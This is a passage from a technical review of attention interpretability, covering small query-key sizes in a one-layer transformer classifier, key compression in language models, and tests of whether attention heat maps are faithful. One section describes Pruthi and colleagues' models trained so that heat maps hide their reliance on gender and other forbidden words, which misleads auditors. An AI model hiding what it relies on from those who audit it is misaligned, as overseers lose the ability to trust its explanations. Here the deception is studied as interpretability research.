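At key size 1, Add beats Con on TREC by half a point, or two or three questions, which is far too few to rank them. Because both classifiers answered the same questions, the most informative figures would be how many each got right that the other got wrong. If Con alone were right on 30 questions and Add alone on 33, the difference would be 0.6 points, and chance could easily produce such a split.

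Con's 4.4-point lead on SST at key size 1 stands out. If the two test scores were independent, the margin of error for their difference would be 2.9 points, so the choice of test sentences probably doesn't explain the lead. But the embeddings start at random, so two runs of the same design can also end with different accuracies. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report how many runs they made or how much the runs varied.

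The Yahoo results suggest that accuracy can vary widely between training runs. Add scored 68.8% with keys of size 64, 64.9% with 128 and 68.3% with 256. The test set's margin of error is only 0.4 points, and there is no obvious reason for 128 to be worse than both 64 and 256, so an unlucky training run is a more likely cause. If a run can lose more than three points with about a million training texts, the SST result could easily be an accident too. Add also recovered to 63.3% on SST with keys of size 8.

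With 500 questions, every TREC accuracy should be a multiple of 0.002, but eight of the 18 are not, including Add's 0.841. They may be averages over several runs, or over two test batches of slightly different size. Either would be harmless, but how much to trust a difference between two entries depends on which it is.

### Why larger keys might do worse

The scores must have fallen because the larger encoders learned worse solutions than they could represent. An encoder with keys of size 64 has the capacity to do everything that one with keys of size 1 can, since training could set the other 63 entries to zero and adjust the scale of the queries.

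Overfitting is one possible reason. The query and key matrices of the eight heads have 8,192 entries in total at key size 1 and about 2.1 million at key size 256, and only 17,500 IMDB reviews remain for training after the validation split. Yao and colleagues also use overfitting to explain why halving the keys helped on their small Wikipedia collection, where perplexity was 37 on the training text and 127 on the validation text. That gap disappeared on the larger collection, where smaller keys hurt performance.

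The classification results don't follow this pattern. Con also loses accuracy with larger keys on Yahoo, which has 980,000 training texts after the split, and on Amazon, which has 2.5 million. Add has about 1.8 million more parameters than Con at every key size, yet it loses less accuracy. Overfitting may contribute on the small datasets, but it seems a poor explanation for the large ones. Accuracies on the training texts would help settle whether overfitting is the cause.

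The fixed learning rate may be more important. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates so that early steps are roughly as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A logit is the sum of d_k products divided by √d_k, so an update that moves all the products in the same direction moves the logit by an amount proportional to √d_k. The logit moves eight times as far with keys of size 64 as with keys of size 1, and sixteen times as far with keys of size 256. A learning rate that suits the smallest keys could make training unstable with the largest, and choosing the rate separately for each size might remove much of the decline.

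This possibility weakens any claim that small keys are better for classification. It has less effect on the claim that they are good enough, because tuning can only raise the scores at size 1. The score a well-tuned Con would reach with keys of size 64 remains unknown.

Bhardwaj and colleagues speculate that low-dimensional keys suit simple tasks and that harder tasks may need more dimensions, but they leave the question to future work. They also suggest that Add's extra parameters may protect it from the larger keys. A version of Con with as many parameters as Add would have tested this.

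### Do these tasks need attention?

A head with one-entry keys can still be very selective, so the success of such keys doesn't mean that attention hardly matters for these tasks. In the review "dull plot but brilliant acting", suppose the five keys are 1, 0, 0, 2 and 0, and the query at the first position is 1. Softmax then gives "brilliant" a weight of 0.56, the same as in the earlier example, whereas equal attention would give it 0.2. With a query of 2, its weight rises to 0.84.

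One-entry keys limit each of the eight heads to a single ranking of the words. The query can reverse that ranking or make the attention weights more or less even, but it cannot otherwise change the order.

This hardly limits a classifier that reads only the first position. Larger keys could help it only by making the important words depend on the text's first word. There is little reason for the important words in a film review to depend on whether it begins with "the" or "this". TREC may be an exception, because a question that starts with "who" needs a different kind of clue from one that starts with "what". Even there, Con did best with keys of size 4.

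The benchmark therefore can't really test how much small keys limit a head's ability to compare words. Whatever the key size, this classifier never uses the attention between "not" and "dull" unless one of them is the first word in the text. A deeper network would use it.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how much the learned attention weights contribute to accuracy. The classifier could do well by weighting all the words equally and relying on the values and the feed-forward part. Bhardwaj and colleagues didn't train a version with uniform attention, so their scores can't rule this out.

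They also compared their encoders only with each other, not with a pretrained classifier such as BERT. Their networks had to learn every word from the labelled training data, which for TREC was about 3,800 questions. A pretrained network starts with representations learned from large amounts of text, and its later layers may rely on attention patterns that a single layer trained on a few thousand questions would not develop.

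### Small keys in larger models

Most recent work on small keys aims to save memory. When a language model writes text one token at a time, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. For a model with seven billion parameters and a context of 128,000 tokens, Yao and colleagues estimate that keys a quarter of the usual size would save 25 gigabytes per user. A classifier that reads a review once keeps no such store, and this work wasn't designed to make attention weights easier to interpret, but it does show how much small keys reduce performance when a model has many layers and uses every position.

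Shrinking the keys modestly raises perplexity in models trained from scratch. Yao and colleagues trained language models of the Llama design with about 100 million parameters, in which keys normally have 64 entries per head. Perplexity rose by 4.3% with keys of 16 entries, 7.2% with keys of 8 and 11.0% with keys of 4. The 4.3% rise matches the figure for their much smaller model of an older design. In the classification benchmark, cutting the keys from 64 entries to 16 would have improved Con's average accuracy.

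Yao and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model performed no worse with quarter-size keys, but it was trained on only about three tokens per parameter, and they acknowledge that the smaller keys may modestly reduce performance with more training.

Perplexity can also hide a loss on a particular task. Compressing the keys of the language model Mistral-7B to a quarter of their size reduced its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 38.4% to 16.5%. Retraining the query and key matrices on Wikipedia text left perplexity about 2% worse than in an uncompressed model with the same retraining, but the compressed model scored 25.8% on GSM8K and the uncompressed one 29.9%. Only retraining on GSM8K's own practice problems brought the two close together, at 52.0% and 53.7%. These results are a reason to measure accuracy on the task itself when choosing a key size for a classifier.

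An outside test of thin keys was less favourable. In *RACE*, Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of compressing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the accuracy of the model with thin keys was so low that it fell outside their plot. The comparison may be uneven, because they describe a short round of retraining for their own method and one rival, but not for thin keys. In Yao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, retraining reduced the perplexity increase caused by quarter-size keys from 27.6% to 1.8%.

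Many language models use RoPE, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Tenison and colleagues prove that a compression method that keeps some entries and drops others must keep or drop both members of each pair to leave these rotations intact. The small classifier avoids this restriction because Con and Add receive positions through the embeddings, so they can use keys of any size, even 1.

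The method used to shrink the keys also matters. *KQ-SVD* (Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau, 2026) proves that compressing the keys alone is not the best way to approximate the attention matrix, because attention depends on the products of queries and keys. *KV-Latent* (2025) shrinks existing models' heads and varies the query-key size and the value size separately, because the two need not be equal. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* uses small queries and keys only to choose quickly which tokens to load, then uses the full ones to compute the final weights and output.

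In *DimPO*, Lanz, Cui and Parthasarathi (2026) projected the queries and keys of four language models from 128 entries to fewer and left the values at full size. On short tasks, some projections to 64 entries kept 98% of the original score if they changed no more than the last 40% of the layers. With better training objectives and up to half of its layers changed, an eight-billion-parameter model kept about 95% of its score on a test with 4,000-token inputs.

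Lanz and colleagues compared a projection trained to copy the original attention weights with one trained mainly to keep the keys in the same order of importance. At 64 entries, the first was closer to the original weights, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of 0.26 against 0.57, but the second generally did better on the tasks. Changing two weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.91 and 0.09 gives a divergence of about 0.56, and a reader would notice that change in a heat map. A model can therefore keep most of its accuracy while its heat maps look quite different.

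Good performance doesn't require separating keys from values. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) uses one stored vector as both the whole value and half of the key. A model with this design and 1.47 billion parameters had a perplexity of 10.12, slightly better than the 10.20 of a common design with separate keys and values. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer decoupled keys, and the case for them has to rest on any benefit to the attention weights.

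### Computing queries and keys from the original words

*Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) decouples queries and keys from the rest of the network in another sense. Normally each layer computes them from the vectors it receives, which after the first layer already mix information from several words. The paper trains language models in which every layer computes queries and keys from the original word embeddings, while the values still come from the current layer. A one-layer classifier already does this, since its only layer receives the embeddings.

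They wanted to find out which parts of attention a language model needs. They trained versions with exactly the same number of parameters, about 500 million, on up to 15 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, accuracy at predicting a missing word in the LAMBADA dataset, and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Source of queries and keys | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
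|---|---|---|---|
| Current layer (standard) | 51.9% | 22.9% | 38.1 |
| Original embeddings | 49.4% | 3.3% | 79.9 |
| One fixed passage, whatever the input | 50.0% | 1.4% | 79.1 |
| Alternating original embeddings and standard layers | 51.8% | 23.8% | 38.7 |

Using the original embeddings in every layer doubled perplexity, but average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Alternating the modified layers with standard ones eliminated nearly all of the loss. The modified layers still contributed, because removing them from the trained model reduced its accuracy to chance.

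The third row is the most relevant to a classification benchmark. Xue and colleagues computed that model's queries and keys from the same passage for every input, so the attention weights couldn't depend on the text being classified. Its accuracy still averaged 50.0%, compared with 39.9% for random guessing. A heat map of such a model would highlight the same positions in every text, and the model's average accuracy would give little sign of the problem.

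However, some of the seven tasks are weak tests. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard model scored 56.6%, below the 62.2% from always giving the more common answer. The gap between the models was much clearer on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the standard model scored 60.2% and the fixed-attention model scored 51.2%. An average over easy or uninformative tasks can therefore hide a large difference in what attention contributes, and an average over ten classification datasets could do the same.

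### A checklist for a fair comparison

Someone repeating the benchmark to find out what decoupled keys cost could do the following:

1. Tune the learning rate and regularisation separately for every key size and encoder, with the same number of trials for each. Choose the best key size by validation accuracy, not from the test results.
2. Train each version at least five times from different random starting points, and report the average and the spread.
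3. Match the number of parameters. Con has as many weights as Add with the same key size, apart from small bias terms, if its feed-forward layer has 3,840 nodes instead of 2,048.
4. Compare classifiers on the same test texts, and count how many texts only one of them gets right.
5. Report accuracy on the training texts as well, to distinguish overfitting from failed optimisation.
6. Give separate results for texts of more than 65 tokens, where the two encoders differ in whether a head's weights can be unique.
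7. Train a version with uniform attention, and another with weights that are fixed for all texts.
8. Include deeper networks and tasks that depend on relations between words, such as SNLI with both sentences in a single input.
9. Fine-tune a pretrained classifier on the same data, so that readers can see how much accuracy they would give up by using the small network at all.

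## Testing whether different weights give the same prediction

A classifier can be accurate even if its attention weights hardly affect individual predictions. To measure their effect, researchers change a trained model's attention weights and record how its output changes. Most of the well-known experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used recurrent encoders, which pass information from word to word before the attention layer averages it. In such a model, the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". In a one-layer transformer, each value vector comes from a single word, so the results may not carry over to Con and Add.

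### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace first checked whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. They put one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads in both directions, and trained it on seven two-class datasets, several question-answering tasks and SNLI. For each text, they compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes with a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used how much the prediction changed when they left the word out.

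They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.37, a little over two thirds of the pairs are in the same order. The table gives the average τ, as a range where the two classes differ.

| Dataset | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, feed-forward encoder | Leaving words out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
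| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words could lower τ because their ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out rankings, which was still higher than either ranking's agreement with attention, by more than 0.2 on average.

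Agreement with attention was much higher for the feed-forward encoder, which processes each word separately. The low figures therefore seem to come mainly from how the recurrent encoder mixes words. A one-layer transformer also computes its values word by word, so it would probably score closer to the feed-forward encoder, whatever the size of its keys.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. For the negative review in their opening example, the predicted probability of "positive" was 0.01 and the median change was 0.006. Many other predictions also changed little, even when one word had a large weight. The main exception was notes that the model had labelled as diabetic, perhaps because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

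Shuffling only tries random rearrangements of the weights, so they also searched for adversarial weights. For each text, an optimiser looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words. In many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum difference.

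One predicted probability can't determine the weights on an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, so other weights that give the same prediction had to exist. The experiment shows that these alternatives can be very far from the original weights. Efficient attention doesn't remove them, because the alternatives need not preserve the head's output.

The tolerance of 0.01 also lets the classifier's score change more for some texts than for others. The classifier converts this score into a probability. If the probability is 0.5, the score can move by only about 0.04 before the probability changes by 0.01. If the probability is 0.01, the score can rise from −4.6 to −3.9 or fall without limit and still stay within the tolerance. Adversarial weights are therefore easiest to find for confident predictions.

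### Why a separate adversary for each text proves less

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no trained model produced these weights. This matters because a real model uses one set of parameters for all texts, whereas the search could set the weights separately for each text.

Three two-word reviews show how much this matters. Suppose each word has a fixed attention score and a fixed value: 2.2 and 1 for "brilliant", 0 and 1 for "moving", and 2.2 and −1 for "dull".

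| Review | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| brilliant, moving | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 |
| moving, dull | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.8 |
| brilliant, dull | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

A search on the first review alone could swap its weights to 0.1 and 0.9, because both words have the value 1. A model with different scores could not do this and keep all three outputs. To preserve the second output, "dull" must score 2.2 more than "moving". To preserve the third, "brilliant" must score the same as "dull". The first review then gets its original weights back. (A model that could also change the values would have more freedom.)

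Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained the adversary as a complete model. Its training objective rewarded predictions close to those of an ordinary BiLSTM and attention weights far from the BiLSTM's, with a coefficient setting the balance between the two. The F1 scores in the table are for the positive class.

| Dataset | Difference in weights (maximum 0.69) | Average change in prediction | F1 of adversary | F1 of ordinary model |
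|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| IMDB | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| IMDB | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| Diabetes | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 | 0.775 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter say that the separate searches made the weights look easier to manipulate than they are, because those searches had found larger differences in the weights for the same change in the predictions. On IMDB, though, the trained adversary supports Jain and Wallace's main claim, since a single, coherent model attended to very different words and classified the reviews just as well. On the diabetes notes, moving the weights that far lowered F1 by 8.5 points.

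Attention weights can also differ between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the BiLSTM from eight random starting points and found that the weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot on notes without diabetes. A large adversarial difference on those notes is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### Replacing the weights with equal ones

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that one should check whether a task needs attention before asking whether attention explains a prediction. They trained the same network with every attention weight fixed at 1 divided by the number of words. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from the later experiments, reasoning that attention is not an explanation if the model doesn't need it.

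This goes slightly too far, because a trained model can depend on weights that another model could do without. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) tested the two cases separately. Its recurrent model scored 90.7% on IMDB. Training the model with equal weights from the start lowered the score by 0.8 points, whereas imposing equal weights on the finished model lowered it by 6.3 points and shuffling the finished model's weights lowered it by 5.1. A model therefore hardly needs learned attention to do well on IMDB, but a model that has learned it does use it. Judging a heat map from a particular classifier requires changing that classifier's attention weights after training.

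### Giving the weights to a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights identify useful words. They took the weights one model had assigned to the words in each text and fixed them in a second model, which processed each word without information from its neighbours. The table shows the second model's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
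| Learned by the second model itself | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights worked best on all three datasets, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights did worse than equal weights on SST and IMDB, although the adversary itself classified those texts well. The adversary could attend to an uninformative word whose vector contained information from its neighbours, but the second model received only the word itself.

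The result shows that ordinary weights tend to fall on words that are informative in themselves, but not that they explain the BiLSTM's predictions. The adversary computed its predictions from its own weights, so weights can score poorly here and still accurately describe what the attention layer averaged. A poor score does mean that a reader who looked only at the highlighted words would be misled.

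### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set weights to zero instead of rearranging them. After each removal, they rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, because otherwise the average would shrink in a way that never happened in training. In "dull plot but brilliant acting", removing the weight of 0.56 on "brilliant" would raise the weight on "dull" from 0.21 to 0.48 and the other three weights to about 0.17 each.

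They used reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon and questions from Yahoo, sorted into five or ten classes. In their main model, the final attention layer weights whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. They compared the effect of removing the sentence with the highest weight with that of removing a random one. Depending on the dataset, 84% to 90% of decisions stayed the same in both cases. In about 8% to 12% of texts, the decision changed only when the top sentence was removed. It was much rarer for the decision to change only when the random sentence was removed. The highest weight is therefore some indication of which sentence influences the decision, but usually no single sentence was decisive.

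Next, they removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, then repeated the test with an order based on gradients. For each of the 16 models with an encoder that mixed neighbouring words, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such an encoder, decisions changed after far fewer removals, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's results for the feed-forward encoder.

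An item may have influenced a decision even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged, because another passage may justify the same label. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem with whole attention heads. When two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both may have a large one. Serrano and Smith partly address this by removing words cumulatively, but for some texts they had to remove so many that the list would be useless as an explanation. They did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, the kind that transformers use.

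### Training a model to hide what it uses

An auditor might use a heat map to check whether a hiring model relies on gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models that would pass such a check while still using the forbidden words. They added a penalty to the training objective,

−λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words),

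which grows as those words receive more weight. The coefficient λ sets its strength.

One of their tasks was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender was a useful clue. In another task, they attached a neutral Wikipedia sentence to each film review and marked the review itself as forbidden. The results below are for BERT with λ = 1 and the penalty averaged over heads.

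| Task | Attention on forbidden words, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 13.9% → under 0.001% | 97.2% → 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 80.8% → under 0.001% | 100% → 99.9% | 72.8% |
| Sentiment of a review | 59.0% → under 0.001% | 90.8% → 90.6% | 50.4% |

The manipulated models must still have used the forbidden words, because a model without access to those words could not have scored so well. Pruthi and colleagues examined two simpler models by setting the remaining attention on pronouns to zero. A BiLSTM still identified gender in over 99% of biographies, because its recurrent connections had already carried the information to other positions. The accuracy of a model without these connections fell to about 50%. It had learned very large vectors for the pronouns, so even a tiny attention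 weight had a large effect.

In BERT, they blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words at every layer, so only the classification token could collect information from both. They did not trace how BERT worked around the penalty. If the penalty applied only to the final layer, the classification token could have collected information from the forbidden words in earlier layers.

They also showed three graduate students 50 predictions from each of three BiLSTMs, with words highlighted by attention. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and 0% with manipulated attention, though the models were equally accurate and all relied on gender. The students rated the manipulated highlights 2.67 out of 4 for how well they captured the reasons for the predictions, close to the 3.00 for ordinary highlights. Highlights from Wiegreffe and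 Pinter's adversary scored only 1.00, because the adversary usually put all its weight on one uninformative word.

The experiment shows that a heat map is weak evidence when the person who trained the model has a reason to deceive. It doesn't establish how often ordinary heat maps are wrong, because three students are a small sample and ordinary training does not reward hiding anything.

### What happens in transformers

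Vashishth and colleagues propose that the type of task explains much of the disagreement. In their recurrent models that take a single text, a word's weight depends only on its own vector and parameters that are the same for every text. Attention then acts as a gate that lets some words through more than others, and they argue that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. In models that take two texts, the weights on one text also depend on the other.

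Training with equal weights reduced accuracy on SNLI from 75.7% to 33.9%, but this result is much less informative than it looks. In the model as described, the classifier receives only a weighted average of the first sentence's vectors, and the second sentence affects only the weights. With equal weights, the classifier gets no information about the second sentence, so it is unsurprising that accuracy fell to about chance for three classes. The Con and Add versions for SNLI pass both sentences to the classifier, so equal weights would probably reduce their accuracy much less.

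Unlike the recurrent models, BERT performed substantially worse even on single texts as Vashishth and colleagues shuffled its attention weights in more and more layers. They attribute the drop to self-attention, which computes weights for every word relative to every other word and so is more than a gate. But shuffling several layers also gives the later ones inputs unlike any in training. This is good evidence that BERT depends on its attention as a whole, but much weaker evidence that one row of weights in one layer identifies the words behind a label.

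*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the attention matrices of pretrained transformers with constant ones, the same for every input, and often found no large drop in performance. This is compatible with the shuffling result if much of BERT's attention follows fixed patterns, such as attending to the previous position, because a constant matrix can preserve those patterns while shuffling destroys them. According to Kadem and Zheng's review, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little.

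In the one-layer classifier, the only relations between words that affect the weights are those with the first word, so the classifier is closer to a gate than to BERT. BERT's sensitivity to shuffling is therefore a poor guide to how Con and Add would behave.

### Moving attention in language models

In 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested similar interventions on models that generate text. It added a constant to the logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, and checked that attention to them rose, which it did by 16% to 24% at the strongest setting. GPT-2 and the smaller of two Llama models showed no significant benefit. The larger Llama model got worse, by up to 5 points, in only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points when the relevant word was near and lost up to 1.5 points when it was farther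 away, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The shift was small in absolute terms. In OPT, the average weight on these words rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and the paper confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens. The lack of benefit may therefore mean the intervention was weak where it mattered, or that these words already received enough attention. The result doesn't show that attention has no influence.

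*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted five kinds of message into a model's input and compared the attention each received with its effect on behaviour. A message with scrambled words received the most attention but had no effect, while the only message that changed behaviour ranked third in attention. The result is a reason not to infer influence from average attention, but it is not a causal test because the paper measured attention without changing it. The evidence is also limited to 36 matched cases and to weights from one layer, averaged over heads.

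*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) includes a causal test, but of weights on the outputs of earlier layers rather than on words. In one part of the network, the original embeddings had less than half the weight of the current layer's input, but removing them reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current layer's input. A source with a small weight can therefore be the most important one, as in Pruthi and colleagues' models with large pronoun vectors.

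Zeroing attention weights is harder to interpret in deep models. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets a model's attention to an earlier step of its reasoning to zero and rescales the rest, as Serrano and Smith did. The paper describes this as an approximation, because the keys and values of later steps already depend on the removed step. The same problem arises in a classifier from the second layer onwards.

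### Which tests a decoupled classifier could pass

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran none of these interventions on Con or Add, but some of the outcomes follow from the design of the two encoders.

| Test | Result in favour of the heat map | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Look for other weights with the same head output | None exist | Add passes as long as T has full rank |
| Search each text for other weights with the same prediction | None are very different | Nothing, and some alternatives almost always exist |
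| Train a whole model as an adversary | Different weights cost accuracy | Nothing, though small keys may limit the adversary |
| Replace the trained model's weights with equal ones | Accuracy falls | Nothing |
| Set the largest weight to zero | The decision changes | In Add, a change in the head's output, but not in the decision |
| Penalise attention to chosen words | The model can't use those words without showing it | Nothing |

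Add's design can guarantee a pass only on the first test, which none of the 2019 experiments ran, because they all compared predictions. If shuffling the weights in Add left its predictions almost unchanged, the weights would still be unique, but the heat map would do little to explain the label. A large change in the predictions would show that the weights matter. Attributing that effect to the wider values would also require showing that a Con model with the same number of parameters was less sensitive to shuffling.

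Unique weights don't prevent deliberate hiding either. Add could give "Ms." a weight of 0.01 and a very large value, and that small weight would still be the only one consistent with the head's output. If the biography began with "Ms.", the residual connection would provide a second way to hide it.

Smaller keys don't affect the separate searches, which overwrite the weights after softmax. They might affect an adversary trained as a whole, which has to produce its weights from queries and keys. With keys of size 1, each head is limited to something close to the fixed scores in the three-review example. The adversary could still change its values and divide the work among eight heads, so it might succeed anyway. Researchers could test whether small keys make a heat map harder to replace in practice by training such adversaries at several key sizes and recording how much accuracy each loses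 as its weights move away from the original ones.

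## Testing whether the most attended words matter to the decision

Overwriting attention weights shows how much a network depends on them, but a person reading a heat map looks at words. A more direct check is to remove the most attended words from the text, run the classifier again, and record how far its confidence falls. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined two measures of this kind that many later papers have adopted.

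### Deleting words from one review

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when one deletes the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is the drop when one deletes all the others:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here x is the text, r is the set of top-ranked words, and m is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full text. If the top words determine the prediction, comprehensiveness is high and sufficiency is low. (The second name is confusing, because a low score means that the words are sufficient.)

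The table applies both measures to the review "dull plot but brilliant acting", using the attention weights from the earlier example and invented probabilities. Here, the classifier gives the full review a 0.80 probability of being positive.

| Word | Attention weight | Probability without this word | Probability with this word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| plot | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
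| but | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| brilliant | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| acting | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Deleting "brilliant" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.50, while deleting a random word gives 0.10 on average. Keeping only "brilliant" gives a sufficiency of −0.15, compared with 0.27 for a random word. On both measures, the most attended word does much better than a random word.

Now take the top two words, "brilliant" and "dull". Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.50 for "plot but acting" and 0.70 for "dull brilliant". Comprehensiveness falls to 0.30 and sufficiency rises to 0.10, both worse than before, because "dull" counts against the prediction.

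DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one cut-off. Their formula divides by the number of sizes plus one, apparently to include a step at which nothing is deleted. For the two sizes above, comprehensiveness would then be (0 + 0.50 + 0.30)/3 = 0.27 instead of 0.40. Other papers use other sizes, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The smallest sizes also mean little in short texts. In a five-word review, 1%, 5% and 10% are all less than one word, so the score depends on how the software rounds.

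DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings, which makes their attention results much easier to interpret. Their model passed BERT's output through a recurrent network and then one attention layer, and the attention weights they scored come from that layer, not from BERT itself.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, attention | Sufficiency, random |
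|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

The most attended words clearly outperform random words only on film reviews. On e-SNLI, keeping the most attended words preserves less of the model's confidence than keeping random ones. Without the random columns, a comprehensiveness of 0.105 on e-SNLI would look nearly as good as 0.129 on film reviews.

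### Delete, mask or replace

One can delete a word, replace it with a neutral mask token, or substitute words from another text. Each method does more than remove the word's information. Deletion shortens the text and shifts the later words. A mask token keeps the length, but the model may not have learned to ignore it. Substituted words look natural but can add new evidence.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared five ways of removing tokens from the input to BERT and its relative RoBERTa. Each method removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. Using a mask token or blocking attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. Setting embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy on SST-2 by up to 10.5 points more than using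 the mask token did, and deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did.

The choice between deleting and masking words doesn't always matter. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found similar sufficiency scores for both methods with four small transformers, though it kept words that people had marked, not words that a model attended to. The choice made a large difference in *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tested attention in GPT-2 on 100 SST-2 sentences. With deletion, the most attended words beat random ones in 59.8% of comparisons, but with two kinds of mask they did so in only 12.9% and 13.4%. GPT-2's training included no masks, and Basu and Chakraborty discard the masking results as artefacts.

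Deleting a word causes a further problem in the one-layer classifier of Bhardwaj and colleagues, which computes the label from the first position. Deleting "dull", the first word, moves "plot" into that position, so "plot" supplies both the query and the vector in the residual connection. The drop in confidence would partly result from this change. If attention to "dull" were blocked instead, its vector would still reach the label through the residual connection. Putting the same start token before every review would avoid both problems.

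### How many words and which heads

The ranking of methods can reverse depending on how many words are kept. On German reviews, Basu and Chakraborty kept between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted how often GPT-2's most attended words beat random ones. As the share kept grew from 10% to 50%, the win rate of attention rose from 47.2% to 66.6%, while that of a gradient-based ranking fell from 54.5% to 42.0%.

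A transformer also has many sets of attention weights, one for each head, and the smaller BERT has 144 heads. Basu and Chakraborty averaged the weights over all layers and heads of their models, but a poor score for such an average doesn't show that every head is uninformative. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) instead chooses among several combinations of heads and layers for each prediction, based on how well each scores on a faithfulness test.

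Choosing the head or the average that scores best, then reporting its score on the same texts, makes that score too optimistic. If all 144 heads ranked words at random, about seven would still beat 95% of random rankings. A fairer procedure would choose on one set of texts and report the score on another. The problem is smaller for the one-layer classifier, which has only eight rows to choose from, one per head.

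### Shortened texts are unlike the training texts

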